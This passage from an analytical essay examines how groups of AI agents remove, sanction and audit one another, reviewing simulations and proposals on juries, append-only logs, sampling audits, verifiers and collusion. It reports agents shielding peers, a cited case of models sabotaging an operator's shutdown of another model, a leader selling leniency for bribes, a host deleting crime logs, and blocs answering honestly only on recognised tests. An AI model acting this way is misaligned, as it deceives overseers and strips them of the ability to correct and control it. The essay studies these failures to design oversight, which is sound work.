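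A ballot on exclusion should therefore state who would leave and when. However, naming the agent brings self-interest into the vote. When the ballot named the agent who would be excluded, agents' support for the law was 37 points lower if they were the one named than if a peer was. This is a good reason not to let the named agent vote.

Removal can also fail when it depends on the agent's consent. In another scenario that Zarov and colleagues ran, an underwater crew was running out of air, and two of its eight members had to leave for the others to survive. Agents chosen by lot complied 61% of the time early in training and 68% at the end. In two of the last 30 runs, most of those chosen stayed, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out for everyone. To make removal reliable, software would have had to carry out the crew's decision.

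Agents also protect their peers in ways other than voting. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* cites earlier research in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model.

### Sanctions that do not stop the offender

Convicting an agent does little good if the sanction doesn't change its behavior. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested whether sanctions changed offenders' behavior in their simulated town of ten agents, where an agent could punch, intimidate or rob another, or set fire to a building. A victim or witness could report the crime, and the software automatically sanctioned the offender if the report was proven.

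In one version, proof depended on witnesses. In the other, every action left a signed record that could serve as proof. Each version ran five times, for two simulated days:

| | Proof from witnesses | Proof from signed records |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports | 21 | 36 |
| Share of crimes that led to a sanction | 14% | 31% |

Better proof more than doubled the share of crimes that led to a sanction, but two thirds of crimes still went unreported. Agents reported only 16% of crimes under witness proof and 4% under signed records in an earlier experiment, where they had to walk to a police station to do so.

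One agent, called Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. This is partly because offenders gained more influence from crimes than they lost from sanctions. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. The offender therefore lost influence on average only if more than 38% (80/210) of its crimes led to a sanction.

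Anchor might have continued anyway, because its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and it treated a report as more conflict in its reasoning. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes under witness proof and 11 under signed records. The drop may have been due to better proof or to the instructions, which told agents in the signed-records version that a reported crime was always proven.

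After a report was proven, offenders also committed crimes against the agents that had reported them. There were 15 such crimes under witness proof and 17 under signed records. In the earlier experiment the figures were 28 and 33, with 25 of the 33 in a single run. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe this as retribution, but Anchor attacked other agents constantly, so some of these crimes would probably have happened without a report.

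Sanctions could also fall on the wrong agents. In the experiment described earlier, one of three organisations ran the central host and cheated. The host let Anchor commit 71 crimes and deleted them from its log. More than half of the victims belonged to the cheating organisation. The other organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, but the host upheld none of them. No agent proposed removing any member of the cheating organisation, though the rules allowed it.

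That restraint was partly reasonable, because the organisation's operator was doing the cheating and most of its agents had done nothing wrong. But removing Anchor would have stopped all the crime. When each organisation kept its own copy of the record and the honest ones had to confirm every action and report, Anchor committed no crimes and none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

These results come from one Grok model, an offender whose instructions encouraged conflict, and scripted cheating. Two simulated days also left little time for a campaign to remove an agent. The researchers helped design the record system that performed best, although they published their plans in advance and reported every run.

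### Paying the agent that sets the fines

Agents that enforce rules may also sell leniency. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, gave each of five agents 10 points a round to keep or put into a shared pool. One of them was the leader for all 15 rounds and could fine the others. Before any payments between agents, each agent's result for the round was

10 − c + ρC − fine,

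where c is its own contribution, C is the group's total contribution, and ρ is what each agent gets back for every point in the pool. If ρ is 0.5, an agent that contributes all 10 points gets back only 5 of them, but the five agents together get 25. An agent that keeps its points is 5 better off at the others' expense, unless the leader fines it.

In some games, agents could also offer the leader points. When GPT-5.6 Luna led with instructions to maximise its own earnings, it fined agents that contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they offered no payment, and 1.8 if they did. At those averages, an agent that gained 5 points by not contributing would end up 2.7 points worse off if it paid the leader nothing, but 2.2 better off if it paid one point. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first also fined agents that paid less, an average of 0.7 points instead of 2.3.

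In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, members hardly ever offered payments, but leaders often imposed fines that cost the group more than the extra cooperation was worth.

The researchers then showed all members the past contributions, the offers to the leader, the leader's decisions on those offers, and the fines. They also ran games with a scripted agent that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. The table gives the change in the group's earnings when this information became public. An asterisk marks a change small enough to be due to chance.

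| Leader's instructions | Luna | Haiku | Luna, with scripted briber | Haiku, with scripted briber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own earnings | −7.3% | +3.7%* | −15.2% | −4.5% |
| Also maximise group earnings | −1.5%* | +0.8%* | −12.4% | −6.1% |
| Put group earnings first | −2.0%* | +9.1% | −3.5%* | −8.6% |

Transparency clearly helped in only one of the 12 cases. The members could see that bribery worked, but they couldn't replace the leader. In Luna groups with the scripted briber, disclosure increased the members' own offers to the leader 9- to 16-fold. Both models are small, and disclosure might work better in a group that can vote its leader out. If a jury has sole power over removals, the operator should send records of payments and favours to someone who can overrule the jury, whether or not the other agents also see them.

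### Planting offenders and innocents

An operator can measure both leniency and wrongful removal by planting cases where it already knows the truth. It can put a real violation into one agent's work, such as the invented interest figure in the loan case, and file a complaint against another agent that has done its work correctly. Some of the wrongly accused agents should give a right answer that most of the group gets wrong, since a mistaken majority would remove those agents. The operator can run these trials on a copy of the group to avoid losing useful agents.

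Suppose six of nine agents run on model A and three on model B. The operator runs 200 trials, with these invented results:

| Accused agent runs on | Offenders removed | Innocents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 50 (40%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Model B | 45 of 50 (90%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Either model | 65 of 100 (65%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The group leaves most offenders in place on model A and expels nearly a third of the innocent agents on model B. In the bottom row, these two problems look like moderate carelessness. The table needs both columns because a group could get a perfect score on innocent agents by never removing anyone, or on offenders by removing everyone.

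Fifty cases per cell are enough to establish a difference as large as 2% versus 30%, which has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Smaller differences require far more cases. The operator would need about 430 innocent agents on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful removal rates of 5% and 10%.

If jurors on model A remove agents on model B more often than their own, they may be taking sides, or they may share a mistake that makes them honestly misread correct work. To separate the two explanations, the operator can present the same case twice and change only the label on the accused. If the removal rate changes with the label, the jurors are voting by faction, as agents did in the exclusion game. If it stays the same, the operator should look for a shared error.

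The operator also has to check that the jurors saw the evidence. In a pilot for their experiment, Ozer and colleagues found that the scripted agent's message arrived after 36 agents had already decided to submit their work. None of them read it, so their silence can't be used to judge their willingness to report. A log can show which step failed if it records who opened the evidence, who reported it, how each juror voted, whether the software applied the sanction, and whether the offender did the same thing again.

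The trials should cover the conditions the group will face in use. Wu and colleagues would have found no false all-clears if they had tested no more than four teammates. They also found that Claude Opus 5.5 approved a request to disable a required test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, but in 43% to 48% when at least four supported the request. Some planted offenders should therefore have supporters, and some should offer the jurors a favour.

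Measuring retaliation requires a comparison, because a quarrelsome agent will attack some of its accusers by chance. The operator can let two agents witness the same planted offence and randomly choose which one files a complaint. Over the following rounds, it counts the accusations, hostile votes and refusals of help that each witness receives. If the complainants in 50 such pairs face 30 new accusations and the silent witnesses face 10, the extra 20 are a reasonable estimate of the retaliation. Repeating the trials with anonymous complaints would show how much retaliation the operator can prevent by hiding the complainant's name.

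## Adding evidence from outside the vote

Operators can use planted cases to measure a jury because they know the truth before anyone votes. In most real cases, they have to find out the truth another way. The five main ways, ordered roughly from the strongest and cheapest per case to the weakest and most expensive, are mechanical verification, questions with known answers, real outcomes, human review of a sample, and appeal to a body that the agents don't choose.

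Trusted data from outside the vote can settle the mirror-image problem, in which the same votes fit two opposite answer keys. A bloc of agents that can't change the data may still influence which data the operator sees.

### From software checks to appeals

In mechanical verification, a program determines whether the work is correct. The project unsorry, in which AI agents write most of the mathematical proofs, relies on it throughout. An agent takes an unproved statement in the proof language Lean, writes a proof and runs Lean's checker on it. The checker then runs again automatically, and the proof enters the shared library only if it passes. No agent votes, so a majority can't get an invalid proof accepted.

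The checker confirms that a proof fits its statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that in long projects, statements drift and a local repair can damage distant work. The loan case has the same weakness, because a working interest calculator returns $10,000 if the mistaken agents enter 60 days. A bloc therefore has most to gain from writing the statements, tests or inputs. The operator can keep those where the agents can't edit them, and a person can read them, since they are usually much shorter than the work.

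To check work that software can't, such as reading a contract, the operator can mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work. A single loan with a known day count would have exposed agents 1 to 6. These questions miss mistakes on topics nobody thought to include, and the answer key can be wrong, especially if the agents' own model wrote it.

A bloc can also answer honestly whenever it recognises a test. Suppose it gives false answers to 20% of real questions, but spots three out of four planted ones and answers those honestly. It then gets only 5% of the planted questions wrong (0.2 × 0.25). Past work whose answers have since become known is harder to recognise as a test than questions written for the purpose.

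Real outcomes, such as a program that crashes or a borrower who disputes a bill, can reveal mistakes that every agent and human reviewer made. But they come late, and luck affects them, since a sensible loan can still end in default. Some never come. If the group rejects a borrower, the lender doesn't find out whether she would have repaid. A bloc can exploit this by voting down whatever a dissenter recommends, so that events never prove the dissenter right. To prevent that, an operator could carry out a few of the dissenters' low-risk recommendations, chosen at random.

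People can judge matters that no test covers, such as whether an accusation was fair, but they can't read everything. If a person reviews each removal with a probability of 5% and the group makes 20 wrongful removals, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the reviewer sees none of them. A polished report from a large majority may also sway the reviewer, so the reviewer should look at the evidence before the vote count. Software should pick the cases at random, because a bloc that picked them would send the ones it had decided correctly.

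An appeal usually takes the most work per case, because somebody has to hear both sides, but that work goes mostly to cases where someone thinks the group was wrong. The appeal body may consist of people or separate agents, like the independent juries in Google DeepMind's simulation. Agents that only reread the same arguments add opinions but no outside evidence. Appeals also miss wrongful removals that nobody contests, unless software automatically appeals every removal.

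The body that hears the appeal also depends on the record it receives. In the simulated town, the cheating host deleted entries about its ally's crimes from the log. *Institutional AI* (2026) recommends append-only logs, which accept new entries but don't allow changes to old ones. Such a log would have prevented the deletions, but a bloc that controls what goes into the log can still make false entries.

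### How many disputed questions to audit

Suppose a group has split into a majority and a minority that often disagree on yes-or-no questions. The operator believes the majority is right on either 70% or 30% of the disputed questions, and considers both possibilities equally likely. To find out which is true, the operator picks disputed questions at random and has somebody establish the correct answers.

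If the majority turns out to be right on a question, the odds shift by 7 to 3 towards the 70% figure, because that result is 70% likely in one case and 30% likely in the other. If the majority is wrong, the odds shift by the same factor the other way. One result of each kind cancels out, so only the majority's lead matters:

odds = (7/3)^(audits the majority won − audits it lost).

If the majority wins seven audits and loses three, its lead is four. The odds are then (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, the same as after four wins in a row.

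The operator can stop as soon as either camp reaches the chosen lead. The better camp's lead grows by an average of 0.4 per audit (0.7 − 0.3), which suggests that a lead of four takes about ten audits. The exact average number of audits is slightly lower because the wrong camp sometimes reaches the lead first.

| Lead at which the operator stops | Odds in favour of the leading camp | Average number of audits | Chance of picking the wrong camp |
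|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 to 1 | 3.4 | 16% |
| 3 | 13 to 1 | 6.4 | 7% |
| 4 | 30 to 1 | 9.3 | 3% |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 12.1 | 1.4% |

These numbers are the same whether the camps disagree on 200 questions or 20,000, so the human work doesn't have to grow with the agents' output. Humans do need to audit more questions when the camps are close in accuracy. If the majority is right on either 55% or 45% of disputed questions, reaching odds of 30 to 1 takes a lead of 17 and about 160 audits, although picking the wrong camp then does less harm.

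Auditor mistakes also increase the number of audits needed. If the auditor is right 90% of the time, they side with the majority in 66% or 34% of audits instead of 70% or 30%. A lead of five then gives odds of only 28 to 1 and takes about 15 audits. An auditor who always sides with the majority provides no information.

Even a clear result is a poor reason to expel the losing agents, because a minority that is wrong in 70% of disputes is still right in the other 30%.

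If both camps give the same answer to a question, auditing it can't show which camp is better, because both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on one question in ten, an operator who audits at random needs about 93 audits before one camp reaches the same lead of four.

But auditing only disputed questions can't reveal an error that everybody shares. Suppose the group answers 1,000 questions, the camps agree on 900, and 27 of those 900 answers are wrong. Auditing all 100 disputed questions would find none of the 27, while a random sample of 100 agreed answers has a 96% chance of including at least one. An operator therefore needs to audit disputed questions to compare the camps and agreed ones to estimate how often the whole group is wrong.

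A bloc can try to distort the comparison by planting one of its members in the minority to dispute obvious facts. The bloc wins those audits easily and builds up a lead. One defence is to sample only disputes that affected a real decision, and to audit those with the highest stakes separately, because a camp that is right about 70% of small matters could still be wrong about the most important one.

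### A verifier that had the answers

*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tested an outside check against a unanimous group. An AI "doctor" received 50 questions about common medicines, along with advice from four AI assistants. All four recommended the same wrong treatment and cited vague "updated protocols" and safety concerns. For example, they recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for high blood pressure when the right answer was lisinopril.

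The researchers compared three AI doctors. One was programmed to follow any consensus of more than three assistants, one was told to respect the majority, and one was told to reason independently. The researchers then added a verifier agent that checked the prescription against trusted answers and could overrule it.

| Doctor | Prescriptions that differed from the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Programmed to follow the assistants | 100% |
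| Told to respect the majority | 98% |
| Told to reason independently | 98% |
| Told to respect the majority, with verifier | 0% |

The 98% for the independent doctor overstates the effect of collusion. The researchers counted any difference in dose or frequency as a successful attack, and this doctor often named the right drug with a different dose.

The verifier brought in outside evidence, but it had the answer key, as Bashir and colleagues acknowledge, so a perfect score was nearly guaranteed. The experiment shows that a trusted reference can override a unanimous vote if the system allows it. It doesn't test the harder task of finding the right guideline and applying it to a patient.

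The key was also less independent than it sounds, because ChatGPT generated the questions and answers to reflect medical guidelines. A hospital verifier that relied on such a key would repeat its mistakes, however the assistants voted. If 5% of the entries were wrong, the verifier would be wrong in about 5% of cases, and a bloc that could edit the key could raise that rate.

### Auditing the step where agents diverge

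Operators often have no answer key, but they do have the agents' reasoning. Yang and colleagues use it to find the step at which the agents part ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a system called AgentAuditor, which works as follows:

1. Software splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, which produces a tree. Agents share a branch while they agree and separate where they don't.
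3. At each split, an auditor model reads the steps that led up to it and the next few steps on each branch.
4. The auditor picks the branch with better support, judging its facts, its logic, its assumptions and whether it respects the terms of the problem.
5. It follows that branch to the next split and repeats the comparison until it reaches an answer.

In the loan case, all nine agents agree on the principal, the rate and the 360-day year. They disagree on the number of days, so the auditor compares "60 days, because every month counts as 30" with "59 days, because the contract counts actual days". Six agents chose 60 days and three chose 59, but the auditor isn't supposed to treat the number of supporters as evidence.

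Language models may favour the more popular branch anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the auditor on problems with known answers, mixing cases where the majority was right with cases where it was wrong. They tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct when the majority had been right and when the minority had been right.

| Method | School problems, majority right | School problems, only a minority right | Competition problems, majority right | Competition problems, only a minority right |
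|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary AI judge | 90% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
| AI model solving the problem again | 77% | 35% | 75% | 4% |
| AgentAuditor | 97% | 65% | 92% | 82% |

AgentAuditor selects many correct minority answers but also rejects some correct majority answers. On the school problems, it does better than voting if the minority is right in more than about 4% of the cases where either side is right. The ordinary judge would do better than voting only if that figure were above 60%. Across four tests and four ways of organising the agents, AgentAuditor was about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The agents ran on small models, and the gain fell below one point with the best of these models, which already solved most of the school problems.

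Unlike the medical verifier, AgentAuditor adds no outside evidence about the case. The auditor is trained with answer keys, but its verdict on a new question is another model's judgment. If it ran on the same model as agents 1 to 6, it might well pick 60 days. Yang and colleagues also note that the method can do little when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning.

The tree can still make a real outside check much easier. A person could read the one clause on which the nine calculations differ instead of going through all of them. On appeal, the appeal body would also know which fact to establish before deciding whether agent 9 had reported a false result.

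### Whether agents can hold one another accountable

All these checks assume that somebody outside the group makes the final decision. In WIRED's 2023 article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin argued that this can't last, because soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating. He proposed that AI systems restrain one another as human rivals do, for example when opposing lawyers expose the flaws in each other's cases. AI systems would earn rewards, such as extra memory or processing power, for reporting misconduct by their peers.

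Brin requires each system to have a separate identity, tied to a particular piece of hardware so that others can verify it. The systems should also be roughly equal in strength, so that none can dominate. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, on Brin's site, adds that they should differ in type and design and compete fairly. Nine copies of one model don't meet these conditions, and neither does a 100-agent group in which one coalition holds half the agents.

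The fixed identities needn't encourage factions if voters see only aliases that the operator can trace. The rewards are harder to arrange because Brin would reward a report when it stops something bad, and someone has to decide what was bad. If the jury decides, agent 4 is rewarded for its mistaken complaint against agent 9, and agent 9 gets nothing for its correct figure. Rewards improve reporting only if an outside check confirms at least some of the reports.

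In the DeepMind Institute essay *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) give a different reason to take societies of agents seriously. They think artificial general intelligence may arrive as a network of agents that can do more together than any single model can. People would then have to learn to govern the network. They locate the network's collective intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect the agents.

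This supports designing the rules carefully more than it supports leaving agents to enforce them alone. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, accepts that a person, an AI system or a mixed group may fill a role equally well, but argues that a named person must still answer for the whole system. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes sixteen institutions for societies of agents, intended to keep order among the agents and preserve human oversight of them.

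*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) also treats safety as partly a property of the rules and incentives around agents. It suggests that agent societies could encourage original ideas by allowing diversity and departures from the norm, and a group that votes out its dissenters would lose that benefit.

The main objection to mutual accountability is that capable agents may do better by protecting one another. Suppose two agents inspect each other's work, and each values honest inspection at 1 and a pact of mutual silence at 3. Both gain 2 from the pact, even if their goals are entirely different. They would have nothing to bargain over only if one agent's gain were always the other's loss, and nobody knows how to train models with goals so precisely opposed. Agents that share a flaw can also miss the resulting errors in each other's work without any pact.

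Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, replied in 2022 that the cleverness of agents doesn't by itself prove that they will collude. Collusion depends on conditions that a designer can change. It is harder to organise when the systems differ in knowledge, abilities and roles, and when each has a narrow task with limited time and resources. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from an earlier technical report, examines what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligent system. Drexler concludes that designers can readily avoid collusion among systems that only answer questions and don't pursue goals of their own.

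Variety among agents makes a pact between them less likely to survive. Suppose a pact among 20 agents collapses if any one of them reports it, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the pact survives 12% of the time (0.9^20). If they are copies that all make the same decision, it survives 90% of the time. Both figures assume that an agent can report to somebody outside the pact who can check the claim, since otherwise even 20 independent reports would have no effect.

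The reply is weaker when two agents argue freely over many rounds, because only those two could betray a pact between them. It also doesn't address shared mistakes, which involve no agreement to betray.

### Work that no outsider can judge

Brin is right that people can't inspect everything as fast as agents produce it. Sampling partly solves this, because the audit calculation shows that about nine audits can be enough to compare two camps, however much they produce. But sampling doesn't help if people can't judge even one case. For example, agents might disagree about whether a new power grid control system is safe when its design is too complicated for any human team to follow.

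The agents' record on work that people can check may not carry over to harder questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five models, which were right on most ordinary factual questions and wrong on most of the hard exam questions. If the majority camp does better in audits of small repairs to the grid software, the operator still learns little about which camp is right about the whole design.

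Sometimes people can check part of a task even when they can't judge the whole. In the grid example, each camp could predict how the design will behave when a particular power line fails. The operator could then test those predictions in a simulator that neither camp built, and later on an isolated section of the grid. Predictions on which the camps differ are the most useful for comparing them, but the test should also include a few on which they agree. If one camp's predictions keep proving correct, that is outside evidence in its favour, even if nobody understands how it made them.

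A dishonest camp could predict the test results correctly and still hide a fault that appears only under conditions nobody tried. An agent in the other camp may be the only one to suspect the fault. If the group can remove that agent, the operator could lose the warning before finding a way to test it.
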